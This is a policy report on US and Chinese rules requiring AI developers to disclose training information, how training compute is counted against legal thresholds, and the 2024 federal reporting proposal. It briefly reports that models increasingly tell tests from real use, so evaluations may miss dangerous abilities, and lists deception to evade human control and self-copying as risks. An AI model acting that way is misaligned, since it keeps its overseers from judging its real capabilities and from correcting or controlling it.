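# What the United States and China require AI developers to disclose about training, and whether it can support oversight of computing power

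## What training information is and why governments ask for it

Training disclosure means that an AI developer releases information about how it made a model, including the computing power and data it used, the tests it ran and the precautions it took. Developers used to decide for themselves what to disclose, but since 2023 the United States and China have each made part of this a legal duty. American rules mostly cover safety practices, serious incidents and summaries of data. Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public and cover the text used to train a model and the answers it produces.

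Another proposal is for governments to examine or limit AI projects according to how much computing power they use. This would require information, much of which only developers have. It therefore matters whether the disclosures that governments already collect, mostly for other purposes, could support such oversight.

### How developers make a large model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes the work in stages.

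Developers start with a dataset, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In the main training run, called pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet fitted to any particular job. Post-training changes the weights further. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then add filters and tools and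 deploy the result to customers or only to their own staff.

In practice, the stages of training overlap, and developers continue fine-tuning models after release. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger main runs. Some developers also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, to get much of the stronger model's ability at a small fraction of the cost. A rule that counts only the main run therefore covers less of what makes a model capable than it would have a few years ago.

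Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The best-known figure in American rules is 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 100,000 such chips would need under twelve days.

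Regulators like to measure training compute because it depends on physical hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large clusters are detectable, sellers can refuse to supply chips, operations can be counted fairly objectively, and very few firms make the chips. By contrast, data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to track. The paper concedes that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

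### What there is to disclose

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things a company could report when planning a main training run. They include the expected dates and compute, a description of the data, the model's expected capability, and the cluster's location, owner, energy source and total power. The company could also describe its security measures, its plan for monitoring the model during training, and who will test the model and for how long. Belfield argues that companies already have all this information, so reporting it would add little to the cost of a run.

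Other facts, such as test results, are available only later in development. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register that developers would fill in before releasing a model to the public. Each entry would cover the number of weights; the compute used in training, retraining and post-training; the amount, type and origin of the data; an outline of the model's architecture; the hardware; and the results of the developer's tests. Developers would confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

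These items serve different purposes. Compute is a rough indicator of general capability. Data can point to a specific danger. For example, if the corpus contains biological sequences, an evaluator has reason to test whether the model can help with pathogens. The location and ownership of the chips show where a run takes place and which company is responsible for it. Security matters because anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model. Methods are the hardest to report because there is no unit for measuring improvements in training technique, even though they can increase the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Test results come closest to what a government wants to know, but they arrive late, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability.

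### Who receives the information, and when

A developer can disclose training information to the public, to a government in confidence, to an outside evaluator or to business customers who build on its model. The recipient affects what it can reasonably disclose. Belfield, for example, proposes that a company state publicly whether it considers its security sufficient and give the government the details, including where it stands on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Publishing those details would help attackers. Deciding whether to publish compute figures is harder, because they let outsiders estimate a model's capability but also let competitors estimate its cost. Companies cite trade secrets as a reason not to disclose their data, and Belfield notes the allegation that some also fear giving copyright holders evidence for lawsuits.

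Confidential reporting avoids some of these problems but creates others. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's store of sensitive compute data may attract spies. Citizens also cannot judge information that is kept from them. Outside evaluators need access to the model and several weeks to work with it more than they need a document. Business customers mainly want to know the limits of the product they depend on, but they can also help with enforcement. McKernon and colleagues would require them to check that a model is registered before using it.

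When a developer discloses information matters as much as who receives it. Before training, a government can still influence the plan, but it receives only forecasts. During training, the developer can report surprises, which occur because nobody can predict a model's abilities exactly from its inputs. At release, the information is nearly complete, but the developer has already trained the model.

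Developers may also already be using a model before they release it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use their most capable models in-house to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. A disclosure duty that starts at public release does not cover this earlier use. The paper proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of such models, partly in public documents and partly in private periodic reports.

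### How disclosure might lower risk

The simplest argument for disclosure is that a government cannot respond to what it does not know about. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that without visibility into AI development, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. It calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, with protection for whistleblowers. Belfield raises the milder concern that governments may overreact if they learn of a model from a company's blog post. For disclosure to help, governments must require it of every developer able to build such a dangerous model, including one that never releases it. The reports must also arrive early, and officials must have the skill to interpret them. McKernon and colleagues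 count building that skill among the purposes of their register.

Disclosure can also trigger further duties. For example, a developer that reports a planned run above a compute threshold may then have to test the model or protect its weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how such duties could grow in steps. Companies would first notify the government of large runs, later submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need approval before starting, as operators do for rocket launches. For this to work, all developers must count compute in the same way, the threshold must bear some relation to danger, and an authority must have the legal power to act when a developer crosses it. The threshold will also need revision, because better algorithms and chips keep changing what a given number of operations can achieve.

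A third use is to let others check what developers promise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, calls this "trust but verify", which means drawing on developers' knowledge of their own technology and having someone independent validate their claims. Belfield suggests comparing a training run's length, compute, dataset size and expected capability. Scaling laws, the observed regularities that link a model's performance to its size, data and compute, imply that these should be consistent, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions.

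But all four figures come from the same company. Comparing them would catch a mistake or a careless lie, but a consistent false account would probably pass. Verification requires a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, evidence from another source (such as a cloud provider's records, a power meter or an evaluator's own tests), and someone with the right to see both. Existing rules often require less than this. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds the same limit in copyright transparency provisions, which demand less than enforcement would require. Its examples include an American bill and a European Parliament report that would make developers record or itemise their training material, but neither would reveal how far a given work influenced a model's outputs.

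Finally, developers may behave better because they expect others to look. A company that has announced who will test its model, and for how many weeks, finds it awkward to cut the testing short. Belfield expects comparison to help too, because vague reports will look bad beside precise ones. This seems plausible, but it depends on comparable reports, a penalty for false statements, and readers whose bad opinion can hurt the developer, such as customers, investors, courts or a regulator. Without these, a developer's easiest response is to write less. Voluntary disclosure was still limited in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that in that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on reports they submit themselves, average marks were 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for the effects of models after release.

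The four mechanisms do not all work best under the same design. Public pressure requires publication, but a government that wants early warning may learn more from a confidential report. Compute-based oversight depends most on triggers and checking, so a disclosure regime could inform the public well and still do little to support such oversight.

### Which instruments are in force

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the US federal government about planned or ongoing training of models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up voluntary government access to certain models before release. Under its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial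 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the relevant section cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing. How voluntary the arrangement is in practice is open to dispute. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalised the framework in August without publishing it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes it as de facto licensing.

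Six companies also signed a White House accord in September. Duball (2026) describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

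In the United States, binding disclosure duties now come from the states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, covers the laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. It defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Congress is considering several proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones, none of which has passed. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on another, under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure. In China, the main instrument is a set of interim measures on generative AI services, under which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the filing procedure.

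| Instrument | Main subject | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Notice of large training runs, safety test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department reporting rule (2024) | Regular reports under Order 14110 | Proposed; the order behind it is revoked |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Government access to models before release | Order in force; participation voluntary |
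| White House accord with six companies (2026) | Internal controls, outside audits | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Summaries of training data | In force since January 2026 |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | Safety frameworks, incidents | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | Federal regulator, model evaluations | Proposed; SAFE is a discussion draft |
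| China's interim measures on generative AI services | Filing with the CAC before public launch | In force since August 2023 |
| China's rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media | Separate filing of algorithms | In force since 2022 and 2023 |

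## How training compute is counted and who crosses the thresholds

Developers and regulators can calculate a model's training compute either from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, explains both methods in *Estimation*, the guide to its public database of AI models.

### Counting from the model and from the hardware

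A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies every weight it uses by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes about two operations per weight. During training, the program then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, and this takes about four more. The rule of thumb is therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

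The rule counts only the weights used per token, which matters because many large models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few, so counting all its weights would overstate the computation. A token that the developer uses more than once counts each time. The rule leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the same passage. That part grows with the length of the passage, so the rule is less accurate for training on very long texts.

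The hardware calculation is:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the speed chips achieve as a share of their peak speed. Chips lose time waiting for memory or for data from other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%. Outsiders often have to guess this figure, so Epoch prefers to count compute from the model when it can.

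DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough about one model to allow both calculations. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The report also gives 2.664 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours for the main run. An H800 has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so chips running at full speed for that long would have performed about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The first total is about 35% of the second, which is a plausible utilisation, so the two sets of figures are consistent.

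Other figures in the report agree. DeepSeek says it needed 180,000 chip hours per trillion tokens on a cluster of 2,048 chips. For 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives the same 2.664 million chip hours, or about 54 days on that cluster, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that the main run took less than two months.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. The H800's peak speed in FP8 is about twice its 16-bit peak, and utilisation measured against the FP8 peak was only about 17%. The number format does not change the total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations, but anyone checking that total against the hardware must know the format to judge whether the implied utilisation is reasonable.

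Five disclosures made this check possible: the number of weights used per token, the number of tokens, the type of chip, the chip hours for the main run alone, and the number format. Anyone can confirm the first because DeepSeek released the model's weights, but the other four are self-reported.

*EngGPT2* (2026) gives the developer's own compute count for a much smaller model, in a section on classifying it as general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. The main run took about 235,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips at an average utilisation of around 21%. An A100 has a peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which gives 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, matching the developer's figure. Two phases of training on longer texts and the post-training raise the total to 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The match confirms the developer's arithmetic but not its inputs, which all belong to the same hardware calculation. The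 example shows that a developer can produce an itemised count without much trouble when a legal classification depends on it.

### What belongs in the total

Both formulas are simple to apply to a single training run. Most disputes are about which runs, and which other uses of computing power, to add together.

Counting post-training compute can put a model over a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the main training run and 3 × 10^25 in post-training. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above a threshold of 10^26, but the main run alone is 20% below it.

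Whether to count post-training used to matter less. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip hours, or about 0.2%. In *EngGPT2* it was under 1% of the operations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes much more post-training. Beam uses 23.4 billion weights per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so its main run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's. Reflection then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips over four weeks, or about 7 million chip hours if all of them ran throughout. At a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, an average utilisation of only 6% would mean the reinforcement learning used as much compute as the main run.

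It is also unclear how much of that work counts as training, because the model has to write attempts at its tasks before the developer can reward them and change the weights. Beam produced more than 100 million such attempts. A developer who wanted a low total could count only the operations that update the weights. This reading seems strained, since the method requires the attempts, but an explicit rule on whether they count would settle the question.

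**Synthetic data.** Developers also train on text generated by a model. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so if the two models are the same size, generating the data takes at least a third as much compute as training on it. This proportion rises quickly as the developer discards more of the output. If it keeps one token in ten, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training on the tokens it keeps.

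In distillation, much of a student model's ability can come from the compute used to train its teacher. A developer might use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher and 2 × 10^25 to train a student. Each figure is below 10^26, but their total is above it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek reported a training cost of under $6 million for V3, but that figure leaves out the cost of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

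Deciding how much of the teacher model's compute to add is harder than this criticism suggests. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Adding R1's whole total to V3's would count V3's main training run twice, because V3's total leaves out only the post-training that produced R1. Counting the teacher in full would also push small models over the threshold. If a developer distilled one very large model into five small ones, all five would cross it, including any that were too weak to be of concern.

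**Failed and repeated work.** DeepSeek says that its costs exclude earlier research and test runs. Other developers may also abandon a run halfway, or train several versions and keep the best. The formula based on the final model's tokens leaves out this work, while the one based on a cluster's total chip hours includes it. The token formula's factor of six also leaves out recomputation, in which the program discards intermediate results to save memory and has the chips calculate them again later.

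**Merged models.** *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Each expert is a complete model, unlike the experts inside a mixture of experts. The larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion weights per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so another 3 × 10^23 FLOP would bring it to the threshold. Whether V4-Pro crosses it may depend on whether post-training counts, and whether that count includes training every expert model or only the final merging.

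**Number formats and units.** An operation on 8-bit numbers requires fewer chip resources than one on 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so a developer can reach 10^26 operations with less hardware than before. Epoch AI does not adjust its counts for this. *DeepSeek-V4* converts operations into FP8 equivalents when it compares the compute needed to run different models. Analysts also differ in how they count a multiplication followed by an addition, which chips often perform as one step. Epoch counts two operations, which matches how manufacturers usually state a chip's speed. A developer that counted one would report half as much, for example 8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10^26.

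### The counting rules in law

California's SB 53 explicitly counts post-training compute. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in an online collection of AI laws. The total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. The developer with 8 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 3 × 10^25 in post-training is therefore covered.

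The rule does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs. A developer could reasonably leave all three out of its count, since the definition concerns the compute used to train the model and none of them changes that model's weights. The rule also does not weight operations by number format or specify how to count a combined multiplication and addition.

SB 53 separately defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The word "intends" lets the law apply from the start of a run, but only if the developer already plans to use more than 10^26. A developer that plans to use 8 × 10^25 and later decides to add 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would become a frontier developer partway through. The definition also appears to exclude a small company that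 downloads and fine-tunes another developer's frontier model. The resulting model is above the threshold because its total includes the original run, but the company has not itself used that much compute.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California Assembly analysis, the threshold for the original model was 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered was 3 × 10^25 operations. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

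New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, likewise counted a model as a frontier model only if it met two thresholds, 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, so a developer could not avoid the law just by using most of its compute to train the original model. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois needs to compare the three laws' counting rules as well as their thresholds, because any difference could mean that the same model is covered in one state but not in another.

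President Biden's revoked 2023 order also counted integer or floating-point operations towards its 10^26 threshold. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Unlike SB 53, the order had no rule on whether to add post-training to the main run. Its figures applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, so some of the vagueness was probably deliberate. Under the order alone, the developer with 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations could have argued that it was above the 10^26 threshold or below it.

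According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, while SB 1047 would have placed some on companies that supply computing power. Those companies hold records of chip hours, which would give a regulator a second source for the hardware calculation.

China's filing procedure avoids these problems because its trigger is offering a service to the public, whatever compute the model used.

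### A proposal for stricter accounting

Casper and colleagues want rules that leave less room for such arguments. They propose seven principles, which they wrote without any particular law in mind:

1. Count all the computing and technical costs of a project, including making the dataset, training teachers and discarded versions.
2. Leave out free, open resources that other developers produced.
3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests.
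4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger a duty.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year.

The second principle needs a safeguard, because a developer could release a half-finished model, download it again and claim that the earlier compute should not count. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest still counting the compute behind a developer's own recent releases, for example those from the six months before a project begins. The third principle is open to a different abuse, because a developer can describe almost any improvement as safety work. Casper and colleagues propose requiring a written justification that an auditor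 could test.

The sixth principle treats cost and compute as separate triggers, whereas SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act required a model to exceed both limits. Under those bills, a developer that brought its costs below $100 million was exempt however much compute it used. With separate triggers, a developer that replaced expensive human-written data with machine-written data would save money but use more compute, and might cross the compute threshold instead.

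| Compute spent on | California's SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | Counted | Counted |
| Post-training to improve ability | Counted | Counted |
| Training only to reduce risk | Counted if it materially modifies the model | Exempt, with reasons |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Abandoned runs | Not mentioned | Counted |
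| Another developer's open model | In the model's total, but apparently not enough to make the user a frontier developer | Exempt |

Casper and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, a body that large AI companies set up, recommends a narrower count, which covers only end-to-end training and leaves out recomputation and discarded branches. They argue that this would let developers move much of a project into exempt activities. Their argument seems right for synthetic data and teacher models, where the compute clearly adds to what the final model can do. It is less convincing for recomputation, which saves memory without making the model more capable.

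The broader count is harder to verify. An outsider can roughly check the total for a main run from the model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on. No such formula exists for a year of experiments and discarded versions, so a regulator would depend on the developer's internal records and judgement about which experiments belonged to which model. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable here. A developer would also find it harder to know in advance whether it would cross the threshold.

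California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three criteria favour a narrow count. A sensible compromise might be to count only the main run and post-training towards the threshold, and to require developers to itemise the rest in a report. Regulators would then at least learn whether developers were shifting work into the excluded categories.

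### How many models are above each threshold

No government publishes a list of models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The best public count is Epoch AI's, which had reached 33 models at or above 10^25 by mid-2025. Grouping them by the developer's home country gives:

| Developer's country | At least 10^25 FLOP | Estimate above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 2 |
| China | 4 | 0 |
| France | 2 | 0 |
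| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 0 |

The two models in the last column are xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at about 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch calls the second figure speculative and gives a range that begins at 5 × 10^25, so Claude Opus 4 may be below 10^26. Eight of the American models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, so some of them could be above 10^26. Another 22 models are not on the list, but Epoch could not rule out that they had passed 10^25.

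The American share of models rises with the compute threshold. In Epoch AI's count, which runs to September 2025, over half of the models above 10^23 FLOP are American and a quarter are Chinese. Above 10^25 FLOP, the shares are about 79% and 12%. The largest Chinese estimate in the count is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, which is about a third of 10^26. A rule set at 10^26 FLOP would therefore have covered no known Chinese model in mid-2025, while a rule set at 10^25 would have covered four.

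These counts are old, and the number above 10^26 FLOP is almost certainly higher now. An undated summary by Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and says the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs passed 10^27 FLOP during 2026. But not every strong developer has followed the trend. V4-Pro's main training run used less than 10^25 FLOP, yet *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model is only three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning tests.

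Outsiders also cannot always tell whether a model crosses a threshold. Epoch cites the developer's own compute figure as the basis for including only one of the 33 models, Inflection-2. For many others, it estimated compute from test scores, using models with known compute as a guide. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing it above 10^25. Even the estimates Epoch labels "confident" can be off by a factor of three, so a model with a confident estimate of 8 × 10^25 could have used anything from about 2.7 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26. Outside estimates can therefore identify models far above a threshold, but they cannot establish whether a model close to it has crossed.

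In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations would grow to about 30 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and to more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection includes only new main training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model. SB 53 would require more transparency reports than these figures suggest, because a developer must publish one for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version it deploys.

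## Federal reporting in the United States, from mandatory reports to voluntary access

The United States has only once required developers to tell the government about individual training runs, including planned ones. President Biden created the requirement in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the Commerce Department had surveyed the main companies and proposed a detailed rule for regular reports. Later federal arrangements are voluntary and deal mostly with what finished models can do.

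### The 2023 order and its legal basis

An executive order can use only powers that the president already has, so Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law. The act lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It also allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The president had delegated these powers to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, exercises them.

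The order required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report their training activities, security measures and the results of certain tests. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A separate part of the order, described in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, required record-keeping about foreign customers of American cloud companies.

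A dual-use foundation model had to have at least tens of billions of weights, learn from broad data and work in many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of these tasks included helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria still counted if it had safeguards.

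Nobody can test a model for such abilities before training it, so the order used compute as a stand-in, with thresholds of 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained on biological data.

The choice of law affected how BIS justified its questions. In its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS tied them all to defence. It said the government needed to know how many companies were building such models so it could make sure military suppliers had access to them. The government needed safety results because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military equipment, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It also had to prepare for adversaries using models to develop weapons.

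This argument is stronger for some questions than for others. The theft of a model that can help build weapons is plainly a defence matter. It is less obvious that a law about industrial capacity should let the government ask for every safety test of a consumer chatbot. BIS answered that the act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and that military manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, missile launchers and radar. Revoking the order left the legal question open.

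### The reporting rule proposed in September 2024

BIS released its proposal on 9 September 2024. The law firm summary Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes a mandatory duty for both AI developers and computing providers. Its main terms were:

| Field | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Who reports | US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the US |
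| Training trigger | A training run of more than 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months |
| Cluster trigger | Acquiring, developing or coming to possess a cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second |
| First notice | An email to BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October |
| Follow-up questions | Answers within 30 days |
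| Incomplete answers | A corrected version within 14 days |
| Requests to clarify | Answers within 7 days, with extensions on request |
| Quarters with nothing to report | A statement to that effect, for seven quarters after the last notice |
| Publication | None, under the confidentiality rules of the Defense Production Act |

The duty to report depended more on the developer's nationality than on where the chips were located. An American company training a model in a foreign data centre had to report it, but a subsidiary incorporated abroad apparently did not. The duty also covered universities and non-profit organisations. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits, and said the threshold was higher than the compute of "all or virtually all models in use".

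The proposal settled one dispute about counting compute by treating a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It only partly settled whether post-training counts toward the threshold. Its definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the reporting requirement applied to a single "training run" above 10^26 operations. A developer whose main run and post-training crossed the threshold only when added together could have argued that they were two separate runs. BIS could have closed this gap by adding a sentence on when to combine runs. BIS planned a separate survey, with a lower threshold, for models trained mainly on biological data.

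A company planning to start a large training run on 1 September would have had to tell BIS by 15 April, since each notice covered the following six months. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due on 31 May, three months before the run started. Officials would therefore have had time to ask about security while the company could still improve it.

The schedule worked less well for sudden decisions. A company that decided on 20 April to begin an eight-week run on 1 May would not have had to report it until 15 July, after the run had ended. This is unlikely for the largest projects, because companies need months to secure enough chips. It is more plausible for a company that already has the chips and decides to extend a run or add a long phase of reinforcement learning. Requiring companies to report such changes within a few days would have covered these cases.

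The proposal was also slightly inconsistent about whether the quarterly reports would cover completed work. Its introduction said they would cover activities in the past quarter and plans for the next six months, but the instructions for the notice mentioned only plans.

**What to report about a model.** The first notice had only to identify the planned activity. The detail would have come in answers to questions that BIS would send privately, so the proposal contained no full questionnaire. It did require the questions to address four subjects:

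- current or planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical and digital security of the training process;
- who owns and who possesses the weights, and how they are protected;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws or dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

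BIS was interested in red-team results on whether a model made it easier to acquire biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, could use software to influence real or virtual events, or could copy itself. However, the proposal required companies only to report results, not to run these tests, so a company that had done little testing would have had little to report.

The four subjects overlap with much of Belfield's list of what a company could report before training, including security and testing. They do not include a description of the training data, the model's expected capability or an itemised compute total. BIS could have asked for all of these, since its questions "may not be limited to" the listed subjects. Whether a regulator could compare planned compute with the eventual result would have depended on what BIS chose to ask.

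The proposed reporting threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations per second. The proposal did not specify a number format, so this could mean about 100,000 chips like the Nvidia H800 at their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, or about 50,000 with 8-bit numbers. The proposal excluded sparsity, a technique that can double a chip's advertised speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation.

A cluster exactly at the reporting limit, working at 40% of its peak, would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster a quarter of that size would take just under four months. A company could therefore carry out a reportable run on a cluster too small to report, which is a good reason to have one trigger for runs and another for clusters.

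The order required reports of the location and total computing power of each large cluster, but the four subjects in the proposed rule concerned only models. BIS would presumably have added questions about clusters, since the order required it to collect that information.

The cluster reports would also have given the government some information from a source other than the developer. If a cloud company owned the chips, it would have had to report the cluster even if its customer did not report a training run. But officials could not have determined from a cluster's size who used it or for how long. The proposal included no routine inspections, although the Defense Production Act would have allowed them.

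### Burden, secrecy and the choice of threshold

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular for views on the quarterly schedule, the collection and storage of the data, and the thresholds. Agencies normally answer objections when they publish a final rule. BIS never published one, so its fullest defence of these choices is in the proposal.

The reporting burden on companies was modest. BIS expected all new respondents together to spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. Even ten times that would be small for a company that could afford a run of 10^26 operations. BIS defended the quarterly schedule as a compromise between timely information and a predictable routine. A company with no changes to report could say so in a simple notice.

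Keeping the information secret was a more serious concern. BIS called it "extremely sensitive", and its files would have held the locations of the largest clusters, the plans of competing companies and descriptions of how each protected its model weights. Sastry and colleagues warn that such a collection may attract spies. The law prohibited publication unless the president found that withholding the information was contrary to the national defence, but the proposal gave little detail on technical protection. Companies were to send their first notices by email and receive instructions later on how to submit detailed answers.

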